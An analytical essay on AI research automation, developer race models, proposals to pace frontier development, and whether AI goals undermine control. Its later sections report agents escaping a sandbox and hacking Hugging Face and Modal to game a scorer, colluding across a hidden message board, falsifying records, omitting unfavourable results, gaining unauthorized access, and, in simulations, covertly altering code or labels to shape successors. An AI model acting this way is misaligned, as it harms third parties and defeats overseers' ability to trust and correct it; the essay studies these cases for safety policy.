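Whether each new model raises the pace again depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the stock of chips is fixed, and that twice the software efficiency therefore allows twice as much research each month. To double efficiency again, the company must multiply its total effort by 2^(1/*r*). Since it now works twice as fast, the next doubling takes

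2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last one. If *r* is above one, this number is below one and progress accelerates. With *r* at 1.5, each doubling takes 21% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the formula fits an infinite number of doublings into about 29 months. No real system can do that, so *r* would have to fall or some other limit would have to appear.

A shortage of compute for experiments makes acceleration much harder. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labor while compute for experiments stays the same speeds up research by a factor of only 2^0.55. The next doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

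| Value of *r* | Length of the next doubling if experiments are no obstacle | Length if compute for experiments is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times the last | 1.84 times the last |
| 1 | Same | 1.37 times |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 1.08 times |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 0.97 times |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 0.86 times |

With *r* at 1.5, progress speeds up or slows down depending on whether researchers can get enough experiments out of their chips. Better software could also help, because a company that can train an equally good model with half the compute can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. That would bring the threshold back to one, which is why Eth and Davidson's argument about workarounds matters so much.

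This works only if small experiments reliably show what will work in a large model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in software efficiency may have come from a few changes that help more at larger scale. Researchers who could test only small models might miss or underrate such changes. Better data may also explain more of the past gains than better algorithms do. Existing estimates of software progress could change almost tenfold if some of their assumptions changed, so nobody should be very confident about *r*.

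*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute an even larger role. In its model, time horizons grow half as fast if compute does. The study found that horizons rose with training compute in much the same way within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This is good evidence that larger training runs produce more capable models, but weaker evidence that researchers need more compute to find better algorithms, because a comparison within one family doesn't track the discovery of new algorithms.

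*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR expected no significant bottleneck over the next year. Cotra thinks that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by her own calculation, AI has to keep getting more useful just to hold progress at twice the old pace, so a single doubling doesn't show that another will follow. Anthropic thinks limits on chips, electricity or research judgment are unlikely to flatten the trend, because none of the capabilities it can measure has slowed yet.

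The value of *r* also determines whether an early lead grows. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another on the same path, and software efficiency at first doubles every six months, so the lead starts at one doubling. If *r* is 1.5 and there is no shortage of experiments, the leader is about 2.6 doublings ahead by the time it completes its sixth. If *r* is 0.7, it is only about half a doubling ahead by the end of its third. In the first case, the leader has a strong reason to protect even a short head start, while in the second its advantage fades even without a release. Anthropic's redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which are among the figures outsiders would most need to work out which case is closer to the truth.

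## Competition between developers, and whether they could slow down together

A developer that expects automated research to widen its lead has a reason to hurry, and so does every rival that might fall behind. Competition affects both whether developers sell their models and how carefully they use them internally. If a company spends a month testing a new model before letting it work on the next one, a less careful rival gains a month. Many people in the industry say they want to slow down together, so it matters whether developers could agree to this and keep to it.

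### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple mathematical model of this problem. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

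A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range of capability, *μ*, determines how much skill matters. If *μ* is small, the teams are about equally capable, so the least careful one tends to win.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second-best team by *Δ*. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth *s* − *Δ* to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It stops competing when the two are equal, so the safest the leader can be without losing is

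*s* = *Δ*/*e*

or complete safety if *Δ* is larger than *e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can afford twice as much safety, and the chance falls to 40%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't even know that. The table applies their formulas with *μ* = 2.

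| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and, surprisingly, when they know more about where they stand in the race. A small cut in safety changes who wins only if two teams are nearly level. A team that doesn't know where it stands must weigh the small chance of this against the extra risk it takes on if it would have won anyway. But a leader that can see a rival just behind knows it will lose if it is any more careful.

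The results have exceptions. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. With *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. In this case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. If skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can also be safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

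The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race that ends when one developer wins, whereas real developers release a new AI system every few months and can change course after an accident. It treats safety as something that only slows a developer down, although customers will pay for a system that behaves reliably. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster.

Still, the formula *s* = *Δ*/*e* is relevant to who should get access to research-automating AI. A developer that keeps its system private and extends its lead can be more careful, while one that sells the system to a close rival cannot be as careful, unless sharing also reduces enmity. However, the leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety because it has no other use for it. A real company could use the same lead to increase profits or build an even faster system.

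### When slowing down is the better choice

In a simpler version of the problem, two developers each choose whether to pace themselves or race. Suppose each gets 3 points if both pace themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer gets one more point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

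Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2. The table shows one developer's payoffs, and the rival's are the same.

| Developer's choice | Payoff if the rival paces | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone is worth 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if racing alone is worth only 2 | 2 | 1 |

With the lower payoff, a developer does best by copying its rival, so neither gains by switching alone when both are pacing or both are racing. Each developer's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other to pace. If it thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so pacing is better only if *p* is above one half. When racing alone is worth 4, racing is better however much the developer trusts its rival.

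The payoff from racing alone could fall for several reasons, including danger to the racer itself. If the payoff of 4 assumes that nothing goes wrong, and a disaster is worth 0, a developer that expects a 25% chance of disaster from racing alone should value it at 3, and one that expects a 50% chance should value it at 2. A law could also lower the payoff by fining companies that race.

Quick detection also helps. Suppose the rival has a probability *d* of catching the cheating early and starting to race too, leaving both with a payoff of 1. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the 3 from pacing when *d* is above one third. So inspectors wouldn't need to catch every violation, but they would need to catch enough of them before the cheater had gained much.

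The two developers may also disagree about the payoffs. If one thinks the danger is exaggerated and values racing alone at 4, it will race. The other should then race too, even if it is sure that both would be better off pacing. One frontier developer that is confident the danger is exaggerated is therefore enough to prevent a voluntary agreement.

### What developers' behavior suggests

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a widespread belief in the industry that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. A company would not follow through on such a statement if its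 preferred outcome was to keep racing while the others slowed down.

Such statements are weak evidence. A developer gains from its rivals' restraint whichever payoffs are right, so it has a reason to say it would slow down with them even if it wouldn't. OpenAI's public goals are also mixed. In June, it called for an international organization able to slow frontier development, but the same post made an automated AI researcher one of its three main goals (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*). In September, it published details of how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

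What companies have given up is more informative. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause training. The Rundown AI (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) was still on hold on August 26. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

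If racing were always in a company's interest, neither company should have accepted these delays. But OpenAI had to find out what was wrong with its models anyway, because agents that attack other businesses cause problems for a company beyond its place in the race. A six-week delay would also use up only between an eighth and a quarter of the 6 to 12 month lead that Anthropic claimed in June for its Mythos models, if Anthropic still has that lead. So these cases suggest that reckless racing is worth less than 4 to the racer, but not that it is worth less than 3.

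Investors didn't seem to mind when Anthropic announced its delay. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, although one morning's price can't show how investors would react to a year-long delay.

The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. A developer willing to slow down only while its rivals do might want this rule. The rule also means that one careless release could lead a second company to loosen its own requirements.

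### Secrecy and trust

Developers keep their internal models secret, so it is hard for any of them to have good reason for much confidence that rivals are slowing down. A company could slow its public releases while using increasingly capable models for its own research, and outsiders couldn't tell this apart from a real slowdown. The longer developers normally keep models private, the weaker a lack of new releases is as evidence that they have slowed down.

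Armstrong and colleagues recognized this problem in a footnote, warning that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach. In much of their model, secrecy reduces the danger because racing developers are less careful when they know more about their competitors. But once developers have agreed to limit their pace, they need to know that the others are keeping the agreement.

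One solution is to embed an outside evaluator in each company, with access to information that rivals can't see. The evaluator could confirm that the company had respected an agreed limit without revealing how good its best model was or how the company built it. Rivals could then trust each other while keeping private much of the information that would help them compete.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki instead chose to release OpenAI's internal record of how well its base models predict text, while acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo thanking Pachocki and adding, "More than Anthropic did!" The disclosure is a better sign of good faith than a promise because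 it helped OpenAI's rivals whether or not they reciprocated.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on July 28. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They see a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole.

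More than 1,200 AI workers asked Washington to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these tools as a way to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary".

The signatories include Amodei, who runs Anthropic; the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines; Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg; and Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total later reached 1,386.

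Most employees did not sign the open letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a count Andrew Trask made on the evening of July 28, with employee numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

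These shares are weak evidence of how many people disagreed, because the count was taken within a day or so of publication and the organizers seem to have concentrated on senior staff. The absence of SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a more serious gap, and Mowshowitz found it conspicuous. The payoff table implies that one absent frontier developer could undo an agreement among all the others.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the open letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Employees often use open letters to press their own management, but this one is better evidence of what the companies want from the government than of employees rebelling against management.

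Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the letter was "softpedaling". He would have preferred a call for the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought many people would not have signed if the letter had said "stop". Because the wording is vague, people who expect to need a brief slowdown in a few years could sign the same text as people who want one now, so the signatures aren't evidence of agreement on when to act.

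### What the proposals would limit

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. The main proposals differ in what developers would stop doing and what would allow them to start again.

In an older scheme, which Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing*, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who pause too. The advantage is that nobody has to stop until there is evidence of danger. But a developer that reports a failure has to stop its own work, so developers have a reason not to look very hard for failures.

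In June, Anthropic described a broader pause. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. Anthropic did not fill in these details. It noted that arms-control treaties have solved similar problems, but that the necessary trust and inspections took decades to build. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and they use general-purpose chips that a company can own for many other reasons.

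In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed something milder than a pause. Developers would keep training models but would take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators with access like that of its employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with the government's help where the law makes this difficult.
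3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. He wrote that there was little point in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, argues that the extra time matters because safety work takes time, and each generation of AI has to be safe enough before people use it to build the next.

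Amodei made the plan more specific on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

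OpenAI's proposal limits how good a model may become, not how soon developers may use it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki argued in September that no developer should keep scaling at maximum speed, but that the shared safety standards for deciding when to slow down did not exist. On November 22 he suggested common limits that developers would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. After that, a higher limit would apply, with a new milestone.

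Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea on November 30. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they want the limits to depend on how far AI surpasses people, and to loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

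| Proposal | What developers would stop | When | Until | What others must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Certain research and development | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Safeguards are adequate | Honest tests, and a pause by everyone |
| Anthropic's verified pause | Frontier development, or some of it | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | That all developers near the frontier have stopped |
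| Amodei's speed limit | Using a new model to make later ones more capable | Training ends | 14 days have passed, or 60 to 90 under the proposed law | What staff use the model for |
| OpenAI's common limits | Development past an agreed level | A model reaches that level | Monitoring reaches an agreed milestone | The model's level, and whether the milestone is real |

### How much a waiting period would slow things down

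Olle Häggström was scathing about Anthropic's 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, the driver should stop, but Amodei has offered to slow to about 85.

A calculation supports his view that the effect is small. During the wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the difference between the two. If a new model makes research *g* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *W* days delays progress by

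*W*(1 − 1/*g*)

days. With a model that makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait costs less than five days, and even a 90-day wait costs only 30. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that level by four weeks. Six waits of 90 days would delay it by about six months, still well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. His legislation has other parts that could slow development further, but the waiting period would not be enough by itself.

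The wait might still be worthwhile for other reasons. Evaluators would have two weeks to check whether a model was trustworthy before it started work on its successor, and Anthropic could use the model for safety research in the meantime. Anthropic called the wait an experiment, and having practiced a short wait makes it easier for a company to carry out a longer one.

A long wait would also reduce the advantage of keeping models private. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for about three and a half months before the public could buy a model of its class. If they had been required to wait 90 days before using it to improve later models, they could have used it that way for only about two weeks of that time. A developer facing such a wait would lose little of its research head start by selling the model as soon as the wait ended.

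However, compliance with the rule would be hard to check. Better training code can help with both safety and capability, so evaluators would need to judge what each project was for. Dean and Larsen's proposed reports on compute could show how much of it went to research, but probably not which model had written the code. Because the wait starts only after training, the rule would also have to cover unfinished versions of a model.

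### How to measure a common limit

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its log-perplexity is the average of −log(*probability*) over the tokens that actually came next. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities to appear as log-perplexity falls from about 0.70 to 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, the model's typical probability for the correct token would rise only from 49.7% to 50.7%.

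Such a narrow range makes comparisons between companies difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its average per token. If a model's total for a passage is 70 and it splits the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.70. A model that predicted the passage equally well but split it into 105 tokens would score 0.67, already past the entire range.

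Developers could avoid this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead. They would also have to use the same test text, which none of the models had seen in training. These problems are solvable, but the companies would need to solve them before agreeing on a number. The proposal included no initial limit or starting date, according to 凤凰网's *监管风暴前夜，OpenAI首席科学家抛出重磅提议* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage.

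A limit on perplexity does have one important advantage over a limit on training compute. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz pointed out that much of the recent acceleration may come from using chips more efficiently. A compute limit would not restrain a developer whose automated researchers kept finding ways to train better models with the same chips, but a perplexity limit would. However, perplexity describes the base model, and developers can make a model much more capable through post-training or better tools without changing the base model. Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" allows for this, and the other measurements may matter more.

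### The objection that pacing serves the leaders

Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but thinks the industry should not police itself. He objects that Amodei is asking for a slowdown while his own company, Anthropic, is ahead. When Amodei's first essay came out, Anthropic was beating OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That assurance is a sensible way to persuade companies to join, but one would also expect the leading company to want its advantage preserved.

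How much pacing favors the leader depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. A waiting period applies to both, so the leader stays about six months ahead. A cap on capability stops the leader first, while the follower can keep going until it reaches the cap. Karpf's objection therefore applies much more strongly to Amodei's waiting period than to Pachocki's common limits, which would at first restrict the leading companies more than their smaller rivals.

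An agreement among companies could also be illegal, because competitors who jointly hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination need the government's support. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace their development, with almost no further preparation. A law would avoid the antitrust problem, let people outside the industry set the terms, and remove the need for American developers to trust each other's promises. But 凤凰网 notes that Trump has opposed broad limits on AI development, while Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress, prepared to push for stricter rules.

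### The objection that the danger is overstated

Some people see no good reason to slow down. An unsigned opinion in Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* holds that real AI systems have already disproved the chain of assumptions behind the case for a pause, and that researchers need hands-on experience to build defenses. It gives no evidence for the first claim. The second is a reasonable objection to a complete stop but a much weaker one to a slower pace, since researchers could still study today's models.

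Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, express a more careful version of the doubt. They accept that AI is taking over more and more research tasks but found the evidence of faster progress unclear. Epoch AI's index of capabilities showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. If compute is short or research keeps getting harder, automation could end up only maintaining the current pace. METR's later assessment of Anthropic weakens this argument, though it covers only one company.

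They suggest that the two sides could still agree on thresholds. A skeptic who thinks AI will never speed up research fivefold loses nothing by accepting a rule that applies only if it does, while someone who expects this to happen soon gets a safeguard. Once developers crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move people and chips from the riskiest automated research to safety work and to uses of AI in other fields, such as medicine, which could then advance faster even while frontier AI development slowed down.

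This would let society give up much less by slowing down, but the same isn't necessarily true for a company that expects automated research to decide who wins. Such a company would still want to be the one that kept using its chips for research.

### Whether China would join

American developers and policymakers fear that a slowdown in the United States would let China take the lead. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap. Open-weight models in general were about four months behind in 2026. If Chinese developers are also about that far behind, a six-month pause by the United States alone might let them take the lead.

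The gap in compute suggests that the American lead is less fragile. Anthropic's 2025 spending suggests it had a tenfold advantage over MiniMax and Zhipu in compute for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, an advantage of that size makes software progress 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45) if the researchers are equally productive. That comparison leaves out China's largest technology companies, so it probably exaggerates the country's disadvantage. But if American developers slowed down, any Chinese developers that rely on distillation would also slow down somewhat, because they would have fewer new models to copy.

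Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. He wrote in November that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Fist and Khan also want to extend the American lead to gain time. One reader asked how extending the lead fits with slowing down, since it seems to require more work on capabilities. Chip controls are one answer, because they can widen the lead without speeding up American research.

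They may also make China less willing to cooperate. In the race model, the leader's safety is *Δ*/*e*, so a policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the leader no more careful. Such a policy would also mean asking China to accept permanent second place. A Chinese government that expected this might value racing alone at more than 3, however dangerous it thought the technology was.

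Chinese and Western researchers jointly proposed minimum precautions for automated AI research in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025). The group included researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan University and Tsinghua University. None of them can make commitments for a government, but with this agreement to build on, negotiators would not have to begin by arguing about whether the risk exists.

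The US and Chinese governments took a small step during a state visit in September 2026, when the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed the move.

A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular contact may build some trust. But neither government has agreed to slow its developers down or to let the other check what they are training. Without inspections, each government would have to judge the other country's restraint mainly from the models that country's developers released, and those may be months behind the ones the developers use themselves.

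## Whether the system's own goals affect its use and control

Developers can keep an agreement to slow down, or a decision to withhold a model, only if their systems do what they are meant to do, and a system with its own goals might not. A system has a goal, in the sense used here, if it keeps working toward the same outcome when conditions change, for instance by trying a second route after the first fails. It need not be conscious. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, similarly treats an AI's "fears" and "goals" as metaphors, because his argument requires only that systems act as if they had them.

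There are four main positions on how much such goals matter for research-automating AI:

- The system is a tool, so only the aims of the people who control it matter.
- A misaligned system that does AI research could bias the results or pass its own aims to its successors.
- A system with good values could act as a check on people by refusing harmful or unlawful work.
- A system might not want to build a successor, because the successor's goals could differ from its own.

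These positions partly overlap. The same system could cheat on its own tests and still refuse to help someone commit a crime.

### The system as a tool

If AI is only a tool, a harmful act by a model results from a bad instruction or setup. Anthropic at first explained some of its incidents this way. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

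*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Correcting the configuration would keep Claude off the internet during a test, but it wouldn't remove either fault. A model with the same faults could also do harm in ordinary work, where it needs real access to be useful.

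### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is a harder case for the tool view because nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company. OpenAI's technical report describes their actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An unreleased internal research model carried out much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

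*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment and had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

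Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. They tried several approaches at once to find a general way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, many were already confident that their tasks had no solutions, although The Decoder had earlier reported that the attack was meant to find them.

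While the attack was growing, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. Their written reasoning showed that they recognized the activity as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments so that the others could learn something.

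This meets the definition of a goal, because the agents kept working toward a passing score for days, by different routes and against their developer's wishes. But the goal was narrow. Nothing in the investigation suggests they wanted to escape human control for its own sake or influence OpenAI's next model. At least 20% of the agents in the data showed interest in falsifying records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. Where the agents explained this in their reasoning, their aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people.

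The willingness to help other agents may be more worrying than the cheating. Copies of one model share the same tendencies, so hundreds of them can misbehave in the same way at the same time, which hundreds of employees probably would not. Developers also commonly use one AI agent to monitor another, and a monitor inclined to help its peers is less reliable. However, most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these tests never took part in the message board. The tests don't show how many of the agents that never found it would have refused to join.

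The investigation concentrated on one week, and the investigators did not check OpenAI's separate report. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators said it had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

A defender of the tool view could reasonably call all this a defect, like faulty brakes, and OpenAI can certainly reduce the problem by removing impossible tasks. But calling it a defect means giving up the claim that only human aims matter, because the decision about who may use a car with faulty brakes depends on how the brakes fail as well as where the driver wants to go.

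### How a misaligned system could affect research

The second position is right only if a system has an unintended goal, its work lets it affect research or its successor, and its developer doesn't notice the problem or doesn't correct it in time.

The first two conditions already hold to some extent. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents at all the major AI companies. The examples come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents also write much of the research code at Anthropic and OpenAI.

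A system can bias research without any long-term plan. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in Epoch AI's test of original research when it left its lucky reruns out of its write-up. Suppose agents test 100 ideas, of which 10 work. If they report success for those 10 and for a tenth of the other 90, they will report 19 successes, 9 of them false.

If an agent wrongly reports that an idea improves capabilities, the developer will probably discover the mistake when it tries the idea in a larger model and the score doesn't improve. A false report that a new training method makes models honest is harder to catch, because the next model may still look honest on the tests that researchers have. A tendency to chase good scores could therefore damage safety research more than capabilities research, even if the system has no goal of undermining safety.

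Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models covertly changed code or mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. Mislabeling matters because developers can train models on examples that other models have labeled, so a model that changed the labels could affect its successor's behavior without touching the successor's code. The scenarios were artificial and high-stakes, so they show that models can behave this way but don't establish how often they do so in ordinary research.

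There is less evidence that a system would deliberately pass on its own aims. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which a model can make its successor loyal to the model's own values while deceiving the evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from scenarios in popular writing about AI risk, and this one came from the forecast *AI 2027*. A model's answer is weak evidence of what it would do with access to a real training run, because it may just be continuing a familiar story. But the paper's main argument is that training models on writing about misaligned AI can make them misaligned, so these stories may affect how models behave as well as how they answer test questions.

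Developers can't yet reliably give a model exactly the goals they want, and a system that tried to pass its own goals on to a successor would face much the same difficulty. A crude tendency, such as putting too much weight on scores, could spread far more easily than a detailed plan for the future, because nobody has to intend it.

Aims could also drift without anyone trying to change them. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) concludes that alignment can decay exponentially in agents that can alter themselves but choose their actions imperfectly, whereas incomplete knowledge alone doesn't have this effect. As a rough example, if each generation kept 90% of the previous one's alignment, only 53% would remain after six generations. This calculation leaves out corrections people make between generations, but they have less chance to make them when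 AI does more of the work and each generation takes less time.

### What Anthropic and METR concluded

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives the most detailed public argument that a developer's internal models are safe enough to use. Anthropic concluded that the models it covered, chiefly Mythos 5 and Model 2, were "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned across most situations in ways it didn't already know about. It also thought the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and expected little harm from the misalignment it knew about.

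Anthropic was much less confident that it could prevent a catastrophe if a model did have severe, pervasive misalignment. It thought its precautions were only "somewhat likely" to do so. The case for safety therefore depends mainly on the models not being misaligned in this way, and less on Anthropic's ability to contain them. The company was more optimistic about *diffuse sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does poor work across many tasks. For the milder forms of misalignment, it thought its precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from sandbagging too.

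The evidence that a model lacks bad goals comes from Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of the new ones. Both have weaknesses, some of which Anthropic lists itself. A model's behavior could change suddenly with scale, or misalignment could appear only in situations the tests don't cover. Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors of reasoning but can hardly count as independent.

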